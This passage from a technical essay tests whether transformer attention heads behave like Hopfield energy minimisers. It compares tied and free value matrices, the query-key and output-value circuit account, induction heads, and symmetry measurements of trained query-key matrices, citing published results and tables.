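| GPT with 12 different layers | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| One repeated block | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
| One repeated block with an energy | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At the same width, repeating the block causes almost all of the loss in quality. The energy adds only 0.01, which is well within the variation between training runs. At a similar number of parameters, repetition accounts for 0.15 and the energy for another 0.22, which corresponds to a perplexity about 25% higher. Widening helped the energy-based block much less than it helped the ordinary repeated block.

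The 0.22 gap can't be attributed entirely to the value matrix, because the energy also constrains the feed-forward part, and Dehmamy and colleagues found their models more sensitive to training settings than ordinary ones. The gap was narrower on smaller tasks. A repeated ordinary block learned nested list arithmetic with about 23,000 parameters, and the two energy-based versions did so with about 24,000 and 30,000. Dehmamy and colleagues also acknowledge in their abstract that the versions that perform true gradient descent aren't necessarily the best.

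### Scores that carry over between layers

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, start from a larger Hopfield system and take a different lesson from it. The system has two kinds of units. The visible units hold the state x, and there is one hidden unit h_j for each stored pattern. Each kind changes at its own speed:

τ_x dx/dt = Σ_j softmax(h)_j v_j − x

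τ_h dh_j/dt = (score of x with pattern j) − h_j

If the hidden units react instantly, which physicists call the adiabatic limit, each h_j always equals the current score. The visible units then move towards a softmax average, and one full step gives attention. In this account, ordinary attention is a limiting case of the larger system.

Masumura and Taki give them that memory back. Their attention layer computes

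h_j ← α′ h_j + (1 − α′) × (current score)

x ← α x + (1 − α) Σ_j softmax(h)_j v_j

and passes h on to the next layer. With α′ = 0.5, a score counts for a half in its own layer, a quarter in the next and an eighth in the one after that. The change adds no parameters and little computation.

They trained each pair of models from scratch with α = α′ = 0.5 and compared their perplexities:

| Architecture and dataset | Ordinary attention | With hidden state |
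|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, WikiText-103 | 22.87 | 20.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium, WikiText-103 | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| LLaMA, WikiText-103 | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| LLaMA, CNN DailyMail | 19.36 | 18.97 |
| LLaMA, BookCorpus | 23.76 | 23.50 |

The hidden state helped in every case, improving GPT-2 by 6 to 9% but the more modern architecture by only 1 to 2%. For image models, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 77.1% with α = α′ = 0.7. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, the largest model gained almost three percentage points, while the smallest got slightly worse.

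Masumura and Taki varied α and α′ separately to check that both parts of the change matter. Setting either to zero lowered accuracy. However, they ran this test on the smallest image model, and the best accuracy (72.7%) was still below that of ordinary attention (73.1%).

They argue that the hidden state improves results by preventing rank collapse, in which tokens become too similar in deep networks. In eight-layer image models without skip connections, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49% with ordinary attention and 80% with the hidden state. At 12 layers, both fell to 10%, which is chance. In complete GPT-2 models, ordinary attention left many tokens almost identical, and the hidden state left far fewer.

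None of this depends on an energy. The larger Hopfield system has an energy that falls only if the connections from visible to hidden units mirror those from hidden to visible units. Masumura and Taki leave these connections untied, as in an ordinary head, and acknowledge that this breaks the assumption behind the proof that the energy falls. Other researchers had already reused attention scores across layers for engineering reasons. The Hopfield system led to a useful change to the architecture, but the improvement is no evidence that the resulting network lowers an energy.

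### What a free value matrix adds

Experiments have given mixed results on how much ordinary heads gain from an independent W_OV. Tying it to W_QK raises perplexity only slightly in Causal Energy Minimization's models, and a second step can more than make up for the increase. Dehmamy and colleagues also cite He and Hofmann (2024), who found that transformers without skip connections could largely do without W_V and W_O. But the energy clearly hurt performance in Dehmamy and colleagues' comparison at similar sizes, and removing W_V made Ren and colleagues' version based on Newton's method worse. All of these language models had fewer than 300 million parameters, so the effect could be different in the much larger models people use.

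Even if tying W_OV and W_QK doesn't reduce performance, the two matrices may not be nearly proportional in ordinary heads. When a model is trained with tied matrices, other heads and feed-forward layers can learn to compute what the tied heads can't. The only way to find out whether the matrices are nearly proportional in ordinary heads is to compare them there.

There is good reason to expect a difference. A tied head writes W_Q^T k̄, where k̄ is the average of the keys it attended to. Applying the same head's W_Q to this gives W_Q W_Q^T k̄, which never has a negative dot product with k̄. The head therefore tends to make a token a better match for whatever it has just attended to. A memory needs this to settle on a pattern, but a language model may work better if the head passes on something else.

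In the sentence about the cat, a head might attend from "it" to "cat" because "cat" is a noun that a pronoun can refer to. A later layer might need to know that "cat" is singular to choose the right verb form. A tied head can pass on this information only if the key contains it, and then the information also affects which words the head attends to. With a free value matrix, the head can find the word by one set of features and copy a different set.

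## The view that matching and writing are separate circuits

Elhage and colleagues often observed trained heads copying features of this kind. These heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Their account treats each head as two circuits, a query-key circuit (W_QK) for matching and an output-value circuit (W_OV) for writing, and doesn't involve an energy. On this view, an energy can describe only half of a head, because it contains W_QK but not W_OV.

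### Two tables for one head

To show that the circuits are separable, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice on the same text. The second run reuses all the attention weights from the first instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore layer normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity therefore comes from the softmax, which is the part of a head that the log-sum-exp energy describes.

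In a one-layer model, each circuit amounts to a table of token pairs. Let e_a be the vector with which token a enters the model, and let u_c be the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit of token c (the score that the model converts into a probability). Then

e_b^T W_QK e_a = how strongly the current token b attends to an earlier token a

u_c^T W_OV e_a = how much attending to a raises the logit of c

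With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

The tables share only the earlier token a, so a head that raises the right completions can also raise wrong ones. If a head helps a model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its query-key table must make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value table must make "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". The head then also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found unwanted combinations like these in the weights of trained heads. They are good evidence for the two-circuit account, which predicts this kind of mistake.

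The circuits have separate parameters, but they don't learn independently. Let o be the head's output and g the gradient of the loss with respect to o. The derivative of the loss with respect to token j's score (with β included) is

p_j g^T (W_OV x_j − o)

Training therefore raises a token's score if writing more of that token's information, and less of the current average, would lower the loss. The formula doesn't depend on whether the two tokens resemble each other. A query comes to match a key because attending to that key's token was useful during training, whereas a cue in Hopfield's memory matches a pattern because the two are similar.

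### An induction head in energy terms

Elhage and colleagues' best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. In "A B … A", it attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so B's residual stream also contains the information "preceded by A". The induction head's W_K reads this information, while its W_Q reads the identity of the current token, so the query at the second A matches the key at B. W_OV then reads B's own identity and writes it to the output.

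To see what the energy adds, take the text "A B C A" and let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length one. The query at the last position is a. With β = 4, an idealised induction head does the following:

| Position | Token | Key | Attention weight | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none (zero vector) | 0.02 | A |
| 2 | B | a ("preceded by A") | 0.95 | B |
| 3 | C | b ("preceded by B") | 0.02 | C |
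| 4 | A | c ("preceded by C") | 0.02 | A |

The head's output is almost entirely B, the correct continuation. The Hopfield update uses the same weights but averages the keys, which gives 0.95a + 0.02b + 0.02c. Repeated updates converge to about 0.93a + 0.03b + 0.03c. The network has retrieved "preceded by A" from the cue "A", so it ends almost where it started. The energy falls only from −0.513 to −0.516 (without the constant C).

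That would be a success for a memory that repairs damaged patterns, but it is useless for predicting the next word, because the last token already contained A. We could also replace W_OV with a matrix that writes the opposite of B, or nothing, without changing any number in the energy calculation.

A head that followed the energy gradient would write W_QK x_j instead of W_OV x_j. Here, W_QK would read "preceded by A" from B and strengthen A in the part of the current token that holds its identity. An ordinary transformer never writes W_QK x_j. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes W_QK as a bilinear form that is "never applied as an operator". It takes two token vectors and returns a score, while W_OV maps one vector to another. In the idealised induction head, the two matrices also read separate parts of the attended token, so their Frobenius inner product is exactly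 zero and W_OV has no component along W_QK.

Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics can't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also examined eigenvalues, which indicate how far a matrix maps vectors to multiples of themselves. If the explanation is right, both the matching of tokens (through the earlier head) and the copying of tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The induction heads scored very high on both. (Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it, since a matrix can have them and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads.)

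Both circuits of an induction head resemble an identity matrix when expressed in terms of words. The matching circuit matches A with A, and the writing circuit turns B into B. The resemblance disappears in W_QK and W_OV themselves, because the matching circuit also includes the output matrix of the earlier head.

Generating text is closer to repeated retrieval. Once the model has produced B, B becomes the current token, matches the key "preceded by B" and leads the head to write C. The model steps through a stored sequence, which Hopfield's 1982 network could do for only about four patterns. A transformer has an advantage because choosing an output token replaces a blend that is 95% B with B itself.

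### Inferring a head's function from its parameters

If W_OV determines what a head does with the tokens it attends to, we should be able to infer part of the head's function without running the model. Elhelo and Geva tested this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) on six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1.

Their method, MAPS, calculates u_t^T W_OV e_s for every pair of tokens s and t in the vocabulary. To find heads that map countries to capitals, for example, it takes a list of pairs such as France and Paris and counts how often the capital is among the k tokens with the highest scores for its country. Elhelo and Geva use k = 10 for most relations and k = 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing the relation if the capital is in the top k for at least 15% of pairs. They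 chose this threshold partly by comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a head can meet it and still miss most of the pairs.

They applied the method to 20 relations, including translation, verb tenses and first letters. To check its scores, they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output favoured "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter.

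Forcing each head to attend only to the word in question raised the correlation for last letters to 0.67, and for most relations the correlation was then between 0.71 and 0.95. This version doesn't use W_QK, so it mainly tests whether a word's initial embedding is a good substitute for its residual stream deeper in the network. The lower correlation for last letters without the restriction suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

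The stronger evidence comes from removing heads. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of Pythia 12B's 1,440 heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the model's accuracy. They compared the results with those from removing random heads, and also tested the model on control tasks that use other relations.

| Relation | Original accuracy | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
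|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

A matrix absent from the energy therefore identifies heads that a task depends on. The effect was often smaller in the Llama models, but exceeded both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

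The results don't show that W_QK is unimportant, since removing a head removes both of its circuits. If W_OV maps "France" to "Paris", we know what the head writes if it attends to "France" but not when it will attend to it. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limit and add that their method can't describe operations that single tokens don't express, such as those involving idioms or positions.

They also looked for functions that weren't on their list. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they selected the 30 tokens that W_OV lengthens most and the five tokens to which it maps each one most strongly. They then used GPT-4o to look for patterns in these mappings. It found one in 62% of heads, such as a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human raters agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80% of the cases they checked. Heads in the early layers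 were harder to describe, perhaps because they write information that doesn't correspond to words.

A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, uses output-value matrices to find heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south" in models of various sizes. These heads are hard to reconcile with retrieval in the narrow sense, because a memory that restores patterns would leave each word as it is. A head that swaps "hot" and "cold" perfectly would turn the difference between their vectors into its exact negative.

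*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) comes closer to the autoassociative view. It decomposes the weights of heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into pairs of directions, one that the head reads along and one that it writes along. In many heads, the two directions in the strongest pairs have closely related meanings, and the functions these meanings suggest often agree with those found by a method that runs the model on data. But a head that writes something similar to what it reads can still use an unrelated feature to find the position it reads from, as the induction head does.

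Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, works from the query-key side. Bento measures how much rotary embeddings make a head's scoring matrix vary with the distance Δ between two tokens:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Q^T (R_Δ − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Q^T W_K‖²

where R_Δ is the rotation for distance Δ, and the average covers distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the length of the context. If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on the scores at any of these distances.

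Induction heads should have a low ρ, because they look for a matching word wherever it occurs. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and a head's performance on repeated random sequences was between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in one model they were among the lowest 7%. But a low ρ isn't enough to identify an induction head. Bento stresses that ρ measures what a head's weights allow rather than what the head does on a given text.

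When a head has a low ρ, a single W_QK, and so a single energy, is a good approximation for all distances. Induction heads have a low ρ, so their energy is among the easiest to define, even though its minimum does not include the word they write.

Analyzing weights can also be misleading. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) looks for connections between heads by comparing the directions one head writes with those another reads. This method misses some connections that earlier experiments had established, including one in which induction heads influence a later head.

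A single head may not be the right unit. Elhelo and Geva found that, of the heads they could classify, 38% in GPT-2 xl implemented relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise reports that heads have several independent functions, each in its own directions of the weight matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides all the query, key, value and output weights of a layer into simpler components and finds none that belongs to one head alone. The paper calls this evidence indirect, because a component can have weights in several heads without being useful in all of them. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for assigning either one pair of circuits or one energy to each head.

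### The heteroassociative reply

A defender of the Hopfield interpretation can accept nearly all of this. A heteroassociative memory also matches one thing and returns another, so the induction head is a memory of pairs, with "preceded by A" as the address and B as the content. My calculation with repeated updates would then count only against an autoassociative reading, which the defender doesn't need.

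*Universal Hopfield Networks* states this version precisely. It writes retrieval as

z = P · sep(sim(M, q))

The similarity function scores the query q against the vectors in M. The separation function, which is a softmax in attention, exaggerates the differences between the scores, and the projection P maps the results to an output. A head's keys make up M, and the vectors W_OV x_j are the columns of P. According to the paper, the fundamental operation of a transformer is heteroassociation.

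It also predicts that changing P shouldn't affect how many patterns the memory can handle, since the memory selects a pattern before P plays any part. In a test of this prediction, softmax memories received noisy photographs. The heteroassociative memory had to return only the bottom half of the original, and its capacity was statistically identical to that of the autoassociative one.

The same reasoning rescues one of the earlier bounds for attention. Let c again be the lead of the best key over the second-best, before multiplication by β, and let V be the length of the longest vector W_OV x_j. The head's output is then within

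2(N − 1) exp(−βc) V

of what it would write if it attended only to the best token. This is Ramsauer and colleagues' bound with written vectors in place of keys. The 512-token head still needs a lead of about 92 to guarantee an error below 1% of V, whatever W_OV is.

The equivalence no longer holds when several keys share the weight. In both "A B … A B … A" and "A B … A D … A", the last A matches two identical keys and gives them equal weight, so in Hopfield terms the head ends in the same kind of averaged state. In the first text, both tokens write B and the output is exactly B. In the second, the output is half B and half D, which is a reasonable estimate of what follows A but not a retrieved item. Whether averaging does harm therefore depends on what the tokens write, which can't be determined from the energy or the number of tokens that share the weight.

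### What the energy still predicts

Once the projection P is free, the energy no longer determines where the output goes. *Universal Hopfield Networks* builds its energy from the similarity and separation functions alone, so descending it leads towards the stored vectors in M regardless of P. A head's output also isn't a new query for the same head, and it is guaranteed to lower the head's own energy only if W_OV is suitably aligned with W_QK.

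What remains is a theory of how a head selects positions. The energy determines the attention weights, and it also limits how much an imperfect query can change the output. With free values, the derivative of the output with respect to the query is

β Σ_j p_j (W_OV x_j − o)(k_j − k̄)^T

where k̄ is the average key under the attention weights. In the autoassociative case, this expression was β times the covariance of the keys. Now it is β times the covariance between what the tokens write and their keys. If one key has almost all the weight, or the keys that share the weight are nearly identical, the derivative is close to zero for any W_OV of moderate size. Small errors in the query then hardly affect the output, so the head can still correct errors in an address.

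This is useful, but we can derive it directly from the softmax without an energy. The energy added an explanation of where repeated updates end, but that explanation no longer holds when the projection is unconstrained.

*Universal Hopfield Networks* also suggests that transformers may not be working as associative memories to any great extent. In its experiments on storing images, the choice of similarity function made a large difference to capacity. But when small transformers were trained on Wikipedia text with different similarity functions, all those that trained successfully reached similar perplexities. The paper adds that attention weights are usually too spread out to reconstruct exact memories.

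The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, as they partly recognise. Training can adjust the queries and keys to suit almost any similarity function, so a transformer that works as a memory could produce the same result. But the contrast with the image experiments, where the stored patterns were fixed, fits the circuit view that a head learns its own rule for what counts as a match.

The heteroassociative reply also makes the Hopfield interpretation harder to test. The autoassociative version with a shared energy requires W_OV to be proportional to W_QK, which we can check in trained weights. The heteroassociative version allows any pair of matrices, so evidence for it would have to come from how heads choose positions, such as whether the keys that share a query's attention form clusters, or whether a head still finds the right token when its query is slightly wrong.

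## What trained query-key matrices show

Whether keys form clusters depends on the text, but an energy account also requires the weights to have certain properties, which we can check in any released model. Researchers have mostly looked at symmetry. If W_QK equals its transpose, the score from token i to token j equals the score from j to i.

### What symmetry decides

For one token and a fixed set of keys, the log-sum-exp energy exists for any W_QK, symmetric or not, because it depends only on the query and the keys.

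Ordinary attention leaves out the key-side term of the gradient. When tokens attend in both directions and all update at once, it can therefore follow a shared energy only if W_QK is symmetric and W_OV is a positive multiple of W_QK.

In a left-to-right model, later tokens attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so each pair of tokens gets only one attention score, and even a symmetric W_QK wouldn't produce a shared energy. Such models can still have a separate energy for each position, as Dehmamy and colleagues proposed, but that doesn't require symmetry. A low symmetry score is therefore evidence against a shared energy in an encoder like BERT, but it isn't evidence for or against energies in GPT or Llama.

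Trained matrices are never exactly symmetric, so it helps to know what partial symmetry buys. Any W_QK is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T (the transpose of T is −T). Suppose W_OV = W_QK and all scores are so small that attention is almost uniform, and let m be the mean of the token vectors. A small step then changes the shared energy F by an amount proportional to

−(‖Sm‖² + (Sm)^T(Tm))

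The first term always lowers the energy. The second can raise or lower it, but averages to zero over random directions of m and can outweigh the first only if Tm is longer than Sm. In this simple case, a partly symmetric matrix lowers the energy on average, but not necessarily for every m.

### Symmetry in encoders and decoders

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that the training task determines how symmetric W_QK becomes. When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a term a_ij x_i x_j^T to W_QK, where a_ij depends on the prediction error. (The derivation leaves out the softmax.) In bidirectional training, i also helps to predict j, so the pair contributes

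a_ij x_i x_j^T + a_ji x_j x_i^T

This is symmetric if a_ij = a_ji, and Saponati and colleagues assume the two are close. In left-to-right training, only one of the two terms occurs.

The argument is weaker for BERT than it looks, because masked training predicts only a small share of the tokens at a time. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates come from pairs in which both tokens are targets. The remaining updates could still balance out over many texts, since each word serves as a target and as context to the same extent on average.

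To measure symmetry, they split a matrix M into its symmetric part M_s and antisymmetric part M_n and define

s = 2(‖M_s‖² − ‖M_n‖²)/‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They give the range of s as −1 to 1, but this formula runs from −2 to 2, since a symmetric matrix has M_n = 0 and scores 2. Dropping the factor of 2 gives the stated range. For example, the matrix that turned (a, b) into (2b, −a) and raised the energy of two tokens scores −1.6 by the printed formula and −0.8 without the factor.

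None of the published scores exceeds 0.77, so either version could have produced them. BERT-base's score of 0.51 means the symmetric part holds 76% of the squared norm if the range is −1 to 1, but only 63% if the printed formula is right. A random matrix would have about 50%.

The table gives medians across layers for some of the models. It also includes a directionality score, which is negative when a few columns of W_QK are unusually large.

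| Model | Attention | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | both directions | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | both directions | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | both directions | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | both directions | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | left to right | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | left to right | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | left to right | 0.17 | −0.15 |
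| Llama 2 70B | left to right | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | left to right | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | left to right | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Older encoders are clearly more symmetric than decoders. But ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder, has a symmetry score close to GPT-2's and slightly below the 0.19 of DistilGPT2, a small decoder. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings and the older encoders don't, so the training task isn't the only difference between them.

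The scores near zero may come from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head, rather than from left-to-right training. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 and Mistral all use grouped-query attention, while Llama 2 7B and 13B don't and score 0.12 and 0.17. Model size alone is an unlikely cause, because two MobileLLM models with at most 350 million parameters also share key heads and score 0.03 and 0.01.

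Saponati and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training the same 12-layer architecture as an encoder and as a decoder on each of three datasets. The encoders' query-key matrices became more symmetric, especially in later layers, while the decoders' stayed almost non-symmetric and developed strong antisymmetric parts in the middle layers. This supports the claim that the training task affects symmetry, whatever explains the differences between released models.

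All these scores describe whole layers. Saponati and colleagues add up the W_QK matrices of a layer's heads, but no head uses that sum, since each head applies its own softmax. If one head's matrix is the transpose of another's, their sum is symmetric even when neither matrix is.

### Starting from a symmetric matrix

Saponati and colleagues also tested whether symmetry is useful by training encoders that started with W_K = W_Q and comparing them with encoders that started with independent matrices. The speed-up is the share of training that the symmetric start saved in reaching the final loss of the encoder that started with independent matrices.

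| Data | Layers | Loss, ordinary start | Loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 4 | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| Red Pajama (web text) | 4 | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| Jigsaw | 12 | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 12 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| Red Pajama | 12 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Symmetric initialization helped in five of six cases, though it helped less in the deeper models. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those with ordinary initialization.

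However, setting W_K = W_Q gives W_QK = W_Q^T W_Q. This matrix is symmetric, but it also prevents any token from having a negative score with itself and makes tokens tend to attend to similar tokens from the start. The benefit could come from this preference for similar tokens instead of from symmetry. The experiment also left W_V and W_O unconstrained, so nothing required the trained layers to lower a shared energy.

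### Matching a token with itself

In an autoassociative memory, a pattern must match itself well. A token's score with itself is x^T W_QK x, which depends only on S, the symmetric part of W_QK, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero. If S had no negative eigenvalues, no token could have a negative score with itself.

*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) examined 9,512 heads in 14 language models. In every head, S had exactly 2d_k nonzero eigenvalues, half positive and half negative.

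This follows from the architecture. For any token, with q and k its own query and key,

q^T k = ¼‖q + k‖² − ¼‖q − k‖²

If q and k can vary independently, d_k directions raise the score and d_k lower it. Randomly chosen W_Q and W_K almost always satisfy this condition when d_k is at most half the length of a token vector, so the even split is not evidence about training. It does rule out an exactly symmetric W_QK in all 9,512 heads, because the symmetric part would then equal W_QK and have at most d_k nonzero eigenvalues rather than 2d_k.

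Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. O'Desky finds some heads in which the positive eigenvalues are typically larger in magnitude, some in which the negative ones are, and some in which the two are distributed symmetrically about zero. Only the first kind resembles a memory that matches tokens with copies of themselves. The second kind tends to direct attention away from such copies, though it still has a valid energy function for fixed keys.

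### A few large columns

Column k of W_QK multiplies the k-th coordinate of the attended token, so a few very large columns give a few of that token's coordinates an outsized effect on its score.

Saponati and colleagues compute a directionality score by adding up the lengths of the unusually large rows, subtracting the same sum for columns, and dividing by the total of the two sums. The score is −1 if only columns are unusually large. They claim that left-to-right training favours columns because most words serve as context more often than as targets.

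The proof doesn't establish this. The squared lengths of a matrix's columns add up to the same total as those of its rows, so columns can't be larger overall, only more unequal. But in the proof's calculation, a context token makes the rows more unequal and leaves the columns equal. The last step is that large columns are more common, but the lemma cited for it implies the opposite.

The directionality measurements don't depend on the proof, but they are less consistent than the symmetry measurements. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has both the strongest directionality score (−0.79) and the highest symmetry score. The appendix lists Llama 3 8B twice, with directionality scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

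An exactly symmetric matrix has a directionality of zero, so a strongly negative score is further evidence of asymmetry. The directionality score has no other bearing on the energy, because rotating all token vectors and adjusting the weights to match would change the column lengths but leave every attention score the same.

### Computing a head's energy from released weights

We can compute the energy of any trained head on a given text, whatever its symmetry:

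1. Run the model and record g_j, the normalised vector that the head reads for each token j.
2. Compute the queries q_j = W_Q g_j + b_Q and keys k_j = W_K g_j + b_K. The biases b_Q and b_K are learned vectors, which some models, such as Llama, don't have.
3. If the model uses rotary position embeddings, rotate each query and key according to its position.
4. Compute E_i = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β q_i^T k_j) + ½ q_i^T q_i, with β = 1/√d_k and the sum over the tokens that token i can attend to.

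The blog post *Attention as Energy Minimization* provides short code for the last step. With learned projections, a gradient step on this energy averages keys instead of values. For a single head with 512-dimensional keys and token vectors, the code applies the inverse of W_K and then W_V, which recovers the attention output almost exactly. This doesn't work with several heads, because each key then has fewer dimensions than the token vector and W_K has no inverse.

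#### Normalisation and biases

The learned multipliers in layer normalisation affect both queries and keys. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, the effective query-key matrix is Γ W_QK Γ. This matrix is symmetric whenever W_QK is, but if W_QK is only partly symmetric, the multipliers can change the symmetry score. They can change directionality even more, because they rescale whole rows and columns. Saponati and colleagues omit normalisation and biases from their analysis.

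With biases, the score before division by √d_k is

g_i^T W_QK g_j + b_Q^T W_K g_j + g_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The second term favours certain tokens regardless of the current token. The last two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them, and in a model without rotary embeddings the key bias has no effect on the head's output. It still changes the energy by −q_i^T b_K, and because that change depends on the query, it also moves the fixed points. Comparing energies between heads therefore requires a convention for b_K, such as setting it to zero, and another for the relative scale of W_Q and W_K.

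#### Rotary embeddings

With rotary embeddings, the scoring matrix W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K equals W_QK only when the query and key are at the same position. The rotation R groups the entries of a key into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. With 64-dimensional keys and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013.

If a query and key match perfectly in the fastest pair at distance zero, they point in almost opposite directions at distance three. In the slowest pair, they still match almost perfectly at a distance of 1,000.

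Each position still has an ordinary energy. We can rotate each key and query by its own position and treat the rotated keys as the stored patterns. Rotations don't change lengths, so the term ½ q^T q stays the same.

For an encoder with a shared energy, rotary embeddings make the requirement stricter. Two tokens must give each other equal scores at every distance, so

W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K = W_K^T R_{j−i} W_Q

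for all distances. A symmetric W_QK satisfies this only at distance zero. If all pairs turn at different speeds, the condition holds at every distance only if each pair of rows in W_K is a multiple of the same pair in W_Q. Even a symmetry score of 1 for W_QK wouldn't guarantee a shared energy in ModernBERT.

### An energy field is not a Hopfield energy

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, also calculates an "energy" from trained heads, but this is a different quantity. If Z_ij is the score of tokens i and j after division by √d_k, and μ_i is the average score in row i, the energy field is

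E_ij = Z_ij − μ_i

It has one value for each query and key, and a higher value means more attention. A Hopfield energy has a single value for each query, and lower is better. The log-sum-exp part of the Hopfield energy is related to the field by

−(1/β) log Σ_j exp(Z_ij) = −(1/β) [μ_i + log Σ_j exp(E_ij)]

In the sentence about the cat, the scores were 1, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Subtracting their average, 1.8, gives a field of −0.8, 2.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. With β = 1/8, the log-sum-exp part of the Hopfield energy is −34. If we added 10 to every score, the field and the attention weights would stay the same, but this part of the energy would fall to −114. The field therefore determines the attention weights but not the Hopfield energy.

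#### Few components

For a text of L tokens, the scores form an L × L matrix. Its rank is at most d_k, since each score is a dot product of vectors with d_k entries. Lee bounds the rank of the centred matrix by d_k + 1, which can be tightened to d_k because subtracting the row averages is the same as multiplying the score matrix by another matrix, and that can't raise its rank. Both bounds hold for any weights.

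In practice, trained heads use much less than the bound allows. Lee measured how much of the variance a few components capture, using GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 256 tokens:

| Components | All pairs of tokens | Only the pairs the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 76% |
| 10 | 94% | 85% |
| 20 | 98% | 92% |

This matters for memory capacity because the number of patterns that Ramsauer and colleagues' theorem guarantees can be stored grows exponentially with the dimension. If a head's keys varied in only 20 dimensions, its guaranteed capacity would be far below the capacity guaranteed for d_k dimensions.

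But variance in the scores doesn't directly measure retrieval. Lee points out that the softmax amplifies small errors at the positions with the most attention, so the remaining 2% could decide which token a head selects. Some of the variance also has little to do with the query, because some keys have high or low scores for almost every query. In one Llama head, the first token has an average field value of 6.1, which corresponds to a weight about 450 times the geometric mean of its row.

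#### Keys of similar length

Lee also compares the lengths of a head's keys with the ratio

μ_K = L × (largest squared key length)/(sum of squared key lengths)

The ratio of the largest squared key length to the mean squared key length is 1 if all L keys are equally long and L if only one key has nonzero length. Across 5,888 heads in 16 decoders of up to 7 billion parameters, the ratio averaged 1.5, so the longest key is typically about 22% longer than the root-mean-square length. The ratio was below 9 in every head of 15 models, and its highest value in the remaining model was 26.

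This mildly supports the Hopfield theory, because the capacity theorem assumes patterns of equal length. But randomly initialised models also have a ratio of about 1.5, because layer normalisation gives token vectors similar lengths. The ratio is therefore not evidence that training has shaped the keys into a memory, and it doesn't measure whether keys point in different directions.

Lee argues that similar key lengths also cause each component of the field to spread over many keys. The measurements do show such a spread, about as even as in a random vector. But Lee's proof mistakenly bounds a measure of concentration by a number that shrinks to zero for long texts, although that measure can never be less than 1. Removing an extra factor of 1/L leaves a bound too loose to explain the measured spread.

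### The missing comparison with W_OV

Even if a head's W_QK passed every test above, the head would follow its energy gradient only if W_OV were a positive multiple of W_QK. No published study seems to have compared the two matrices within the same head of an ordinary trained transformer.

The closest work compares different heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures how strongly the output of one head lines up with what a later head reads. For a writing matrix W and a reading matrix R, its coefficient is

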